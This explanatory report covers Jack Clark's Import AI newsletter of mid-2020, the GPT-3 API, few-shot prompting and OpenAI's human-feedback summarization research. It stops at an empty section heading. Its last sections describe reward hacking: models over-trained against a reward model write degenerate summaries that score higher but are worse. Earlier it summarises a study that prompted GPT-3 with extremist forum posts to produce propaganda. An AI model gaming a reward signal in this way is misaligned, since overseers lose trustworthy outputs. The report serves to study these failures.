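# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter, July to September 2020: GPT-3 as a paid service, training on human feedback, and who can build large models

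## The newsletter, its author and the thirteen issues

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research and its political consequences, written by Jack Clark, a former technology reporter. In the summer of 2020 Clark was also policy director of OpenAI, which had just begun to let outside developers use GPT-3, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The thirteen issues from July to September 2020, numbers 204 to 216, appeared while philosophers, programmers and researchers on extremism were first trying out GPT-3. During those months OpenAI also published "Learning to summarize from human feedback", a paper on training a model with human judgements. Clark's job gave him a close view of these events and a stake in them.

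### Readers and writer

Clark writes in *Things will be weird. Be not afraid*, the newsletter's introductory page, that its purpose is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. Its readership in 2020 is uncertain. A reading list titled *Newsletters* reproduces an older self-description that gives a figure of "more than ten thousand experts". Clark wrote that description in 2021 or later, since it already calls him a co-founder of Anthropic, and the 2020 audience was probably of roughly that order. It was surely well below the 70,000 weekly readers Clark now reports in *About*, his biography page.

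The notices in the issues suggest who these readers were. Issue 205 advertises for research fellows at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank on AI policy. Issue 215 advertises for researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and includes a call for papers for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Both engineers and policy people read the newsletter, and few publications at the time served both groups.

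Before joining OpenAI, Clark was a journalist who covered distributed computer systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg. He told his subscribers that he would be OpenAI's strategy and communications director, a job that "basically entails explaining AI to the world", including to regulators and journalists, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. By June 2020 he was policy director, and his job included answering critics. Dynamically Typed's *#42*, an issue of another AI newsletter, reports that the researcher Anima Anandkumar had objected on Twitter to racist and sexist text from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and that Clark joined the discussion. He is also listed as an author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. So each Monday he was writing about his employer's product, other people's tests of it, and research by his employer's rivals.

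### What an issue contained

Most of an issue is short items on new papers, products and company announcements. Each item has a headline, usually a joking line beneath it, and then a summary with quotations from the researchers and links for further reading. Clark kept this layout for a long time, and *Import AI 219*, published three weeks after the quarter ended, still has it.

Clark mostly puts his own opinion in a paragraph headed "Why this matters". Issue 214, for example, covers a survey of 121 papers on recognising plant diseases from photographs. Of these, 26 used AlexNet, an image-recognition network that pure researchers had long since replaced. Clark inferred that people who apply the techniques run some years behind the research frontier, however fast it moves. In some items, though, he mixes his judgements into the summary.

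Most issues had a policy section near the end by Matthew van der Merwe, who by September 2020 worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Clark introduced it with a note that he "(lightly)" edited it. Van der Merwe wrote more evenly than Clark and usually put his opinion in a closing paragraph headed "Matthew's view". Issues 210 and 213 have no policy section. Issue 215 has one, but its heading is missing. That section contains the quarter's main discussion of the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple networks become generally intelligent given enough size, data and computing power. Van der Merwe wrote it, since the same run of items advertises jobs at the Future of Humanity Institute, "where I work", and asks for comments on "my section of the newsletter". Without the heading, readers could easily attribute to Clark, OpenAI's policy director, van der Merwe's remark that the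 hypothesis has few proponents outside OpenAI.

Each issue closes with a science-fiction story by Clark, usually under the heading "Tech Tales", and a list of its inspirations. In issue 216's story, a company fills a data centre with machines to learn the company's own behaviour. The machines learn a model of what their human overseers prefer, and that model gradually takes over the overseers' work, until the executives start receiving weekly emails with the subject line "Timeline to Full Autonomy". Clark's list of inspirations begins with learning from human preferences, the idea behind the summarization paper his colleagues had published earlier that month.

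### How Clark disclosed his interests

He disclosed his small interests more carefully than his large one. In issue 215 he shared a call for papers from the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil-society groups, and added that he sat on its working group on publication norms, "so I have some bias here". He did not repeat this disclaimer in issue 219, where he reported that the human-rights group Access Now had left the Partnership and wrote that many corporate members treated it as an extension of their public relations. When he recommended the *State of AI Report* in October, he told readers that he had commented on a draft. *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments* (Clark, 2020) is a forecast he wrote for CSET about the spread of surveillance technology, and when he drew on it in issue 211 he said that the idea was his own.

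Issue 214 has a section called "OpenAI Bits&Pieces" with a single item, about GPT-f, a language model that proves mathematical theorems. GPT-f proved 56.22% of a set of test theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system, and contributed 23 shortened proofs to Metamath, a public library of formal proofs. The heading marks the item as OpenAI news, but Clark doesn't mention beside it that he works there. The items about GPT-3 in issues 214 and 215 don't even appear under that heading.

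Long-time readers knew that Clark worked at OpenAI, and his GPT-3 items were hardly advertising. In issue 214 he called the model "quite dumb for a human" after it scored 43.9% on a new exam-style test. A week later he reported that a model with about a thousandth of its parameters had beaten it on a well-known benchmark. He also ran no item on the summarization paper in any September issue, though someone set on promoting OpenAI would probably have covered it. He may have omitted it out of discretion or because there was too much other news.

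Clark's editing is more awkward. In issue 214 van der Merwe judged that OpenAI's way of releasing GPT-3 "can support important safeguards against misuse", and Clark, OpenAI's policy director, edited that sentence, even if only lightly. Nothing suggests that Clark changed its meaning, but readers couldn't check. Van der Merwe had a similar but milder problem. He wrote warmly in Clark's *Import AI 208* (2020) about an interview with Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute, without mentioning his own connection to the institute. If he already worked there in August, he was writing about a colleague.

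### Terms that recur

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, called parameters. Researchers use the number of parameters as a measure of a network's size. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the largest publicly disclosed model of its type as of October 2020.

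Developers often train a model in two rounds. The first, pre-training, is general and uses a very large body of text. The second, fine-tuning, trains the model further for a narrower purpose, usually on much less material. The same approach works outside language. In issue 213, Clark described models that Facebook had pre-trained on 250 million protein sequences and then released, so that biologists could build on them without repeating the expensive pre-training.

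Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Issue 208 illustrates it with the time Google needed to train ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on its fastest machines. This took hours in 2017, 7.1 minutes in May 2018 and 1.28 minutes in June 2019. For July 2020 Clark printed "0.47 seconds", almost certainly a slip for 0.47 minutes, since the two previous entries are in minutes and he wrote in his headline that Google trained a vision system "in 1 minute". Slips like this are a reason to check his figures against the papers. Even with that correction, training time fell from hours to about half a minute. Clark concluded that researchers who can retrain a network so quickly would try more ideas, and that surprises in AI would come more often.

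An API, or application programming interface, lets an outside program send text to a model and get a result back while the model stays on its owner's computers. In issue 210 Clark summarised an experiment by the independent researcher Roya Pakzad, who imagined a developer asked by Unilever to measure the emotions in tweets about its "fair and lovely" skin-lightening campaign in India. She ran tweets through two commercial text-analysis APIs, from IBM and ParallelDots, and got massively different results. A developer in that position could not inspect either model to see which was wrong.

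### The issues of the quarter

Clark's *Import AI 203* (2020) came out on Monday 29 June and issue 208 on Monday 3 August, five weeks later. The other dates in the table are calculated from this weekly schedule. The table covers ten of the thirteen issues (205 and 208 to 216). Three dots show where a long title has been cut.

| Issue | Date (2020) | Title | Item that matters most here |
|---|---|---|---|
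| 205 | 13 July | Generative models & clones; Hikvision cameras get smarter; and a full stack deep learning course | Clark's essay comparing generative models with human clones |
| 208 | 3 August | Google trains a vision system in 1 minute; Gender+AI = bad; ... | Van der Merwe on what philosophers made of GPT-3 |
| 209 | 10 August | Tractors+AI; AlphaFold makes more COVID progress; and UK government pulls immigration algorithm | Van der Merwe on deepfakes (forged audio and video) |
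| 210 | 17 August | Satellite collisions & ML; helping the blind navigate with Lookout; ... | Pakzad's comparison of two APIs |
| 211 | 24 August | In AI dogfight, Machines: 5, Humans: 0; Baidu releases a YOLO variant; ... | Van der Merwe on the UK exam grades |
| 212 | 31 August | Robots are getting smart; humans+machines = trouble, says DHS; a 10k product dataset | Hivemind, a system for training large models on volunteers' computers |
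| 213 | 7 September | DeepFakes can lipsync now; plus hiding military gear with adversarial examples | Clark's doubts about the open release of a lip-syncing model |
| 214 | 14 September | NVIDIA's $40bn ARM deal; a new 57-subject NLP test; AI for plant disease detection | The 57-subject test of language models; GPT-3 and extremist text |
| 215 | 21 September | The Hardware Lottery; micro GPT3; and, the Peace Computer | A small rival to GPT-3; van der Merwe on the scaling hypothesis |
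| 216 | 28 September | Google learns a learning optimizer; resources for African NLP; US and UK deepen AI coordination | Van der Merwe on three views of how advanced AI may develop |

These issues contain nearly eighty items by a rough count, excluding the stories, and only five are mainly about GPT-3. Four of those five appeared in two September issues, and van der Merwe wrote three. *Import AI 209* covers a weed-killing tractor and protein predictions for the Covid virus, and has nothing on language models. Face recognition comes up often, with items on a wrongful arrest in Michigan, bans in Boston and Portland, and a contractor for the US Department of Homeland Security that lost almost 200,000 face pictures. Robots also appear regularly, including a $600 open-source imitation of Boston Dynamics' roughly $75,000 quadruped. Clark's most emphatic item in August was about a simulated dogfight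 staged by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program from Heron beat a human F-16 pilot five to nil. He called this "a genuinely big deal" because American doctrine relied heavily on pilots and machines working together. He also pointed out that the program had access to the state of the simulation, and wrote a paragraph on why the result might not matter.

### Grades by algorithm

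Both men wrote about exam grades that summer, but they treated the subject differently. The International Baccalaureate organisation could not hold its exams because of the pandemic, so it decided to predict the grades of some 166,000 students from their earlier work. In issue 205 Clark called this "a terrible idea" and a nearly perfect example of how not to deploy an AI system. The organisation was applying an untested model to a very large group, the output would strongly affect the students' futures, and he saw no plan to stop the model from discriminating by sex or race. He did not explain how the model worked. The blog post he linked to, by Ishan Dikshit, refers to a statistical model, so the term "AI system" may overstate its sophistication.

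Six weeks later van der Merwe covered a second failure, in the UK, and this time explained the mechanism. Pupils there had not sat their final exams either. Their teachers had supplied estimated grades, which are usually too high and tend to favour pupils from better-off homes. The exam regulator therefore adjusted the estimates according to each school's results over the previous three years. This corrects for generous teachers, but a strong pupil at a school with a weak record can lose marks because earlier pupils did badly. The algorithm lowered 39% of the teachers' grades. Pupils from the most disadvantaged backgrounds lost more than others and private schools benefited, so a method partly meant to reduce an unfair advantage added to one. After several days of protest the regulator gave every pupil the higher of the two grades.

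In July, Clark objected to the whole enterprise. Van der Merwe thought that handing more decisions to AI systems could do a lot of good, given proper safeguards and public confidence. He objected to the exam affair mainly because "sloppy" attempts like it erode that confidence.

### Clark after 2020

Clark left OpenAI soon afterwards. He co-wrote the paper by Tamkin and colleagues, which grew out of an October 2020 meeting about GPT-3. The paper, dated February 2021, lists him under the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field's progress, while Miles Brundage is still listed under OpenAI. Clark then co-founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. His biography page, which is undated but mentions posts that ended in 2024, gives his role there as head of policy.

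Clark was still writing the newsletter in 2026. *Import AI 482* opens with an item on Chinese researchers who want to use AI to write better software for Huawei's chips. His conflict of interest has grown since 2020, because he now covers an industry in which he co-founded one of the largest firms, Anthropic. He does disclose this on the introductory page, where he calls Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and his former employer "an AI deployment company".

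## GPT-3 as a paid service: prompts, demonstrations and controlled access

In June 2020, OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3, a model they could adapt to a new task by typing a few examples, whereas earlier language models usually needed further training. OpenAI could therefore sell the same model to a legal-research firm and a maker of study software. One group of early users found that this flexibility also made extremist text easier to produce.

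### Setting a task by example

Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They define few-shot prompting as giving a model a few worked examples of a task in its input, without changing its parameters. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. They call the method one-shot when the input contains a single example, and zero-shot when it contains only a plain-language instruction.

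A very short few-shot prompt for translation could look like this:

```
bread = pain
apple = pomme
cheese =
```

GPT-3 processes this prompt as it does any text, by predicting what comes next. The first two lines each pair an English word with a French one, so the most likely continuation of the third is "fromage", even though the prompt never mentions translation. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a user who wants to translate another word tomorrow has to send the examples again.

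With fine-tuning, a developer would instead train the model on a large set of word pairs, which changes its parameters. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Fine-tuned models had so far done much better on most tests, but somebody has to gather a new set of examples for every new task. A model trained on narrow material may also pick up that material's quirks and do badly on anything else.

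The paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in a few-shot prompt, or whether the examples only help it recognise a task from pre-training. The second explanation is surely right for the cheese prompt, since there is plenty of French on the web.

GPT-3 was about ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last figure was the best any system had achieved without looking things up, fine-tuned systems included. On CoQA, which consists of conversational questions about a passage, its score rose from 81.5 to 85.0 as the researchers added examples. GPT-2 had managed about 55. (The CoQA score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale to 100.)

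GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. The researchers also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Larger models tended to gain more from examples in the prompt, which gave OpenAI a reason to sell access to the largest one even though it was the most expensive to run.

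### From research model to product

OpenAI announced its API on 11 June 2020. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, described it as the lab's first step into the corporate world. In the launch post, OpenAI (2020) presented a "text in, text out" interface that people could try on virtually any English-language task and that developers could build into their own products.

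If OpenAI had released the parameters instead, anyone could have run GPT-3 on their own machines, fine-tuned it for any purpose and passed copies on, and OpenAI could not have recalled it. With the API, OpenAI chose who got access, and could monitor their use and cut them off. IPS News' *OpenAI makes an all-purpose API for its text-based AI capabilities* quotes the company as saying it was "inherently safer" to start with narrow access and widen it, because it was hard to predict what people would do with the models. OpenAI said it would immediately ban harmful or abusive uses.

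VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Reddit, the search company Algolia, the chatbot maker Replika and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California among the users who tried the API before its launch. Dynamically Typed, citing Bloomberg, reported that Casetext used the model to improve its search service for legal research, MessageBird used it in customer service, and Quizlet used it to make study materials. Janelle Shane, who writes a humorous blog about AI, used it to build Twitter bots.

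OpenAI offered the beta version only to customers it considered qualified. It was free for the first two months, so OpenAI could start charging in mid-August. OpenAI let in more people during July, and their demonstrations spread widely online. On 22 September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, as part of a partnership the two companies had announced the year before. By then, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API. Other customers continued to access GPT-3 through the API.

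Clark did not mention the licence in issue 216, which came out six days later. That is a little surprising, since two weeks earlier he had written a long item about NVIDIA's plan to buy the chip designer ARM. His job at OpenAI may have made him reluctant to write about its business deals.

### What a demonstration proves

The July demonstrations were striking mostly for their variety. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos* describes people using the same model to answer questions, sort loose text into tables, improve English prose and turn plain requests into computer commands. *GPT-3*, a long collection of experiments by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, adds simple charts, database queries and a plug-in by Jordan Singer for the design program Figma. Gwern did not think that programmers needed to worry about their jobs yet, and was more impressed that pre-training on internet text had produced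 so many different skills.

Each of these examples shows that the model can do the task at least once. That is very useful for computer code, because other people can run the code and see whether it works. But people who post a success on Twitter seldom say how many attempts it took. If a model succeeds one time in ten and its user tries twenty times, the chance of having at least one success to post is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Readers who see only the posts can't tell this model from one that nearly always works. The effect was stronger with hundreds of people trying things at once, since those who got nothing interesting mostly kept quiet.

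The data scientist Max Woolf gave one of the few estimates of how often GPT-3 produces usable text. On 18 July Willison (2020), a programmer who keeps a blog of links, recommended Woolf's post *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API* as "insightful commentary". Woolf had generated tweets with GPT-3 and judged 30 to 40% of them usable. Needing about three attempts for each usable tweet is fine for someone who reads every draft and discards most of them, but it would be unworkable in a service that answers customers without human review. Woolf's figure is one person's judgement of one kind of text, so it doesn't transfer to legal search or code, but it is more informative than a page of selected successes.

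Businesses also worried about failure rates. In issue 210 Clark summarised advice from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that AI companies spend most of their effort on rare and awkward cases. The firm expected most commercial products to combine several specialised models, and said big all-in-one models like GPT-3 were rare.

The reply to Woolf is that a failed prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020) prompted the model for short stories with the same invented title and writer's name, changing only the line above them. The four versions of that line introduced "an award winning short story", introduced just a short story, said "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", or said that the story came from a fan-fiction website. The results matched the author's advance guess about which openings would give the best stories. This makes sense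 for a program that predicts text, since careless writing usually follows a careless introduction. Gwern treats prompting as a kind of programming, and on that view some of Woolf's failed tweets may have come from poorly written prompts.

But if every failure is blamed on the prompt, no result can be evidence against the model. How much it matters that a better prompt might have worked depends on why someone is asking. A company that wants to buy the service should care how often prompts written by its own staff succeed. Someone worried about misuse should care about the best prompt a determined person might find, so a few failures shouldn't reassure them.

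### A test with fixed questions

Standard tests avoid the problem of selection because researchers choose the questions beforehand and count every answer. Johnson's *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* quotes a researcher who complained that the field treated testing as a sideline, used "to show how good their models are". Tests had also fallen behind the models. Clark noted in *Import AI 214* that researchers had to replace SQuAD, a reading test, with a harder version within a year, and that GPT-3 was making even SuperGLUE, a newer collection of language tasks, less relevant.

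Clark covered *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a new test from researchers at Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Illinois. It has around 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional examinations. Some come from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four answers to choose from, so random guessing would score about 25%.

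| System | Score reported in issue 214 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| T5, a general language model from Google | 24.8% |
| GPT-3, version with 2.7 billion parameters | 25.9% |
| UnifiedQA, a system built for answering questions | 38.5% |
| GPT-3, version with 175 billion parameters | 43.9% |

The smaller GPT-3 scored about as well as random guessing. The largest did clearly better, at 43.9%, but that figure slightly overstates its knowledge, because a candidate who knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The model was weakest in subjects that need calculation. The researchers speculated that GPT-3 picks up facts more readily than procedures, so it might be able to state a rule of arithmetic but not apply it.

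In the later version of the paper, UnifiedQA scores 48.9%, ahead of GPT-3, although it is a much smaller system. Clark's remark that GPT-3 had beaten a specialist question-answering system was correct for the version he read, but the later version contradicts it. The contrast between the two sizes of GPT-3 is still valid. By 2026 the best models had largely solved exam-style tests of this kind, and researchers had moved on to harder ones.

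Even a fixed test uses only one way of prompting the model, so better prompts could raise the score. But it does measure how often the model answers correctly across a set of questions that weren't selected for its successes. A reader who had seen only the July demonstrations would probably have guessed a score much higher than 43.9%.

### Extremist text and the case for control

In the same issue, van der Merwe reported a study by the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism that tested whether extremists could use GPT-3 to produce propaganda. For this use, a prompt's best result mattered more than its average. When asked about extremist topics such as the QAnon conspiracy theory without being given examples, GPT-3 tended to give fairly neutral, factual answers. The researchers then added short samples of extremist writing to the prompt. Given posts from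 a neo-Nazi forum, GPT-3 wrote convincing discussions between imaginary members on a range of topics, all consistent with the forum's ideology.

The researchers had needed several hours of training to get comparable results from GPT-2. With GPT-3, they could use few-shot prompting, which took only a handful of examples. This method spared Quizlet from collecting thousands of labelled examples, and it would spare a propagandist from doing so too, or from having to know anything about training models.

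The study looked at what the model could write, not whether such text would persuade anyone. Van der Merwe said he was not sure what the net effect on radicalisation would be. He suggested looking at the printing press, encryption and the internet, which had each made it much cheaper to spread ideas. In August Clark had raised a related doubt about a University College London exercise in which 31 participants ranked AI-assisted crimes at a workshop in early 2019. They had judged some crimes that depend on good machine-written text fairly hard to carry out, and Clark wondered how much GPT-2 and GPT-3 had changed that.

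Van der Merwe defended the API on the grounds that OpenAI had not shared the model and could limit and monitor its use. The Middlebury results support this only in part. OpenAI had admitted the researchers before the launch, so controlled access let outsiders examine the risks early, but it did not stop GPT-3 from writing neo-Nazi forum posts for them. The protection therefore depended on OpenAI choosing users carefully and noticing abuse quickly, and both would get harder with tens of thousands of applicants.

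He also thought the protection would be temporary. He wrote that powerful language models would soon be more widely available, perhaps as open source, and that an OpenAI ban would then mean little to someone who could run a similar model at home. He wanted people to use the time before then to work on better defences, research into where the harm would fall, and cooperation between AI researchers and the platforms where such text would appear. Two weeks earlier he had passed on a forecast of a 50% chance that somebody would open-source a language model of more than 100 billion parameters by the middle of 2022. The first imitations came sooner. *Import AI 241* (Clark, 2021), published on 22 March 2021, six months after van der Merwe's item, had "small GPT-3 replications" in its title. These were smaller than the 175-billion-parameter model, and the test scores suggest that the difference in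 size mattered a lot.

Clark's view of open release is clearest in issue 213, in an item about a program that makes a person in a video appear to speak any recorded words. The researchers in Hyderabad and Bath who published it acknowledged that people could abuse it, and said that releasing it openly would encourage work on detecting fakes. Clark compared this to releasing a poison to encourage an antidote, and asked how much damage might happen in the meantime. He asked for "other, less extreme, solutions" to the problem of publication. His employer, OpenAI, was selling controlled access to GPT-3 that summer, which was one such solution, but he did not mention it.

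### The seller's interest

Critics could point out that OpenAI had a good commercial reason to keep the model to itself. The Next Web briefly complained in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. VentureBeat reported at the launch that OpenAI openly expected the API to be a source of revenue.

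An API suits a seller because customers pay for continued use, competitors can't copy the parameters, and a business that has built its product on the service can't easily leave. Outside researchers lose out because they can send prompts to the model but can't study its internals. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the parameters, so the decision is poor evidence of its motives.

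The two motives would lead to different decisions about how many customers to admit. A company that cared only about sales would have let in paying developers as fast as its computers allowed, whereas OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 well after the launch. This counts somewhat in its favour, though a shortage of computing power would also have produced a waiting list. When OpenAI eventually dropped the list for developers in supported countries, it credited progress on safeguards and mentioned a free content filter. But OpenAI itself judged the safeguards good enough, and it stood to gain from more customers. This doesn't make van der Merwe's argument wrong, since a company that profits from control can still use it to stop abuse, but outsiders had to take a good deal on trust.

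It was quite unclear at the time how much money GPT models would make. In issue 212 van der Merwe listed forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. One gave a 45% chance that GPT language models would generate less than $1 billion in revenue by 2025, and so a 55% chance of a billion or more. OpenAI's revenue came to several billion dollars in 2024 alone, nearly all of it from GPT models, so the forecasters had leaned only slightly towards the right outcome. Much of the money came from subscriptions to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022, rather than from developers paying to send prompts to an API.

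## Training a model on human judgements of summaries

Users of GPT-3 had to coax good writing out of it with prompts, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and much of the text on the internet is poor. On 2 September 2020 a team at OpenAI published a different approach. People compare a model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The team tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, and OpenAI later used the approach to make ChatGPT.

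### Why imitation and word counts fall short

Developers usually taught a model to summarize by fine-tuning it on summaries that people had written. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this training doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. It may penalize a model no more for inventing a fact than for choosing a different synonym. The model also learns to imitate the bad summaries in the collection along with the good ones.

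Researchers then usually scored the results with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "the dog bit the postman". The summary "the postman bit the dog" contains the same words, and three of its four pairs of neighbouring words match. "My pet attacked a mail carrier" is accurate but would score zero.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE scores with people's choices between two summaries. The scores matched those choices about 57% of the time when an ordinary fine-tuned model had written both summaries, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when the team's improved model had written both. ROUGE was therefore least useful for telling which of two good summaries was slightly better.

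### The method step by step

The researchers first fine-tuned a pre-trained language model on Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary of the post. The resulting model, which they call the supervised model, writes passable summaries.

Next they showed people a post with two summaries and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because people struggle to score consistently on an absolute scale, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

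The last stage of training produces about a million summaries, far too many for people to read. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to stand in for the labellers. They took a copy of the supervised model, changed its output to a single number, and adjusted its parameters to make this loss small (the notation here is slightly simplified):

```
loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]
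```

Here x is the post, a is the summary the labeller preferred, and b is the other one. The reward model's scores for the two summaries are r(x, a) and r(x, b). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The logarithm is natural, and E means the average over all comparisons.

If, for example, the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73. The reward model in effect gives a 73% chance that a labeller would choose the first summary, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Reducing the loss therefore raises the scores of summaries that people chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the researchers could shift all the scores to make the Reddit users' own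 summaries average zero.

Reinforcement learning comes last. A second copy of the supervised model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the copy's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. From each score the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

```
R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )
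```

R is the reward that PPO tries to increase, x is the post, y is the new summary, and r(x, y) is the summary's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y when given x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the supervised model. The number β sets how much drift from the supervised model lowers the reward, and was 0.05 in the main runs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sensible summary scores 2.0 and the model in training is 100 times as likely to write it as the supervised model. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.23 and the reward is 1.77. A strange summary scores 2.5, but the model in training is a billion times as likely to write it. (In a 40-word summary, each word need only become about 1.7 times as likely.) The penalty is now 1.04 and the reward 1.46, so the sensible summary gets the higher reward. With β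 at 0.01, the rewards would be 1.95 and 2.29, and the strange summary would get the higher one.

The penalty keeps the model's summaries similar to those that labellers compared, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for other kinds of summary. It also makes the model less likely to settle on a single way of writing.

### The models that learned to copy

OpenAI had tried nearly the same method a year earlier. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on 60,000 human choices, each between four summaries. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model was mostly copying, taking whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

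Copying does have an advantage, because a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each of the two sources and found 26 accurate from one and 29 from the other. When they applied the same training to a model that had first learned from human-written summaries, it copied much less, but only 11 and 20, respectively, were accurate. It paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

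Accuracy only partly explained why the labellers liked copied sentences. The instructions told them to penalize errors but didn't mention copying. Labellers could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the original, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some did little else. The labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so the researchers didn't catch the problem before the model had learned to copy.

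For the new project, the researchers collected labels in large batches and managed the labellers much more closely. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. During paid training, the contractors sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

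On one set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The labellers had apparently learned the researchers' standard about as well as anyone could. But that standard was imprecise, since the researchers, who designed the task, disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the pairs.

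### What the labellers preferred

Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million Reddit posts down to 123,169. Their final data set has 64,832 comparisons of summaries. They trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, both much smaller than the full GPT-3, and then asked labellers to choose between each model's summaries and those written by the Reddit users.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large, trained without human feedback. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 70%.

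Part of this gain came from length, because labellers tended to favour longer summaries and the models came to write the longest ones the rules allowed. Adjusting for length reduced the larger model's figure from 70% to 65%. The human summaries were also fairly easy to beat, since ordinary Reddit users had written them under their own posts. Labellers gave these summaries a perfect overall mark 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger model's. OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human level.

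The researchers also tried the models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Labellers rated the resulting summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
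| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained with human feedback summarized news almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on news, and its summaries were little more than half as long. About two thirds of the Reddit posts it had trained on were about relationships, so it had evidently learned something about summarizing in general.

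The highest rating, however, went to simply copying the article's first three sentences, which needs no AI. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred those sentences to the reference summary. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, and they often assume that the reader has seen the headline. A model that imitated them perfectly would still be rated below the copied opening, which is a good argument against training by imitation alone.

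### Pushing too hard on the reward model

The researchers also tested the effect of training a model too far towards a high score from the reward model. They trained several models with different values of β, using an earlier version of the reward model, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved with a little training, but with more, the reward model's scores kept rising while the labellers' opinion fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

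One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a demand for a change of "policy". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent were similar, with stock phrases about a "reasonable compromise offer" and a misspelled plea for help.

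Another of the team's tests suggests where the pleas came from. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Many of the posts in the data did ask for advice, so a closing question had probably been a sign of a good summary. Reinforcement learning finds and exaggerates such regularities. The larger reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but in about 42% of cases it scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once.

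### The reviewers' objections

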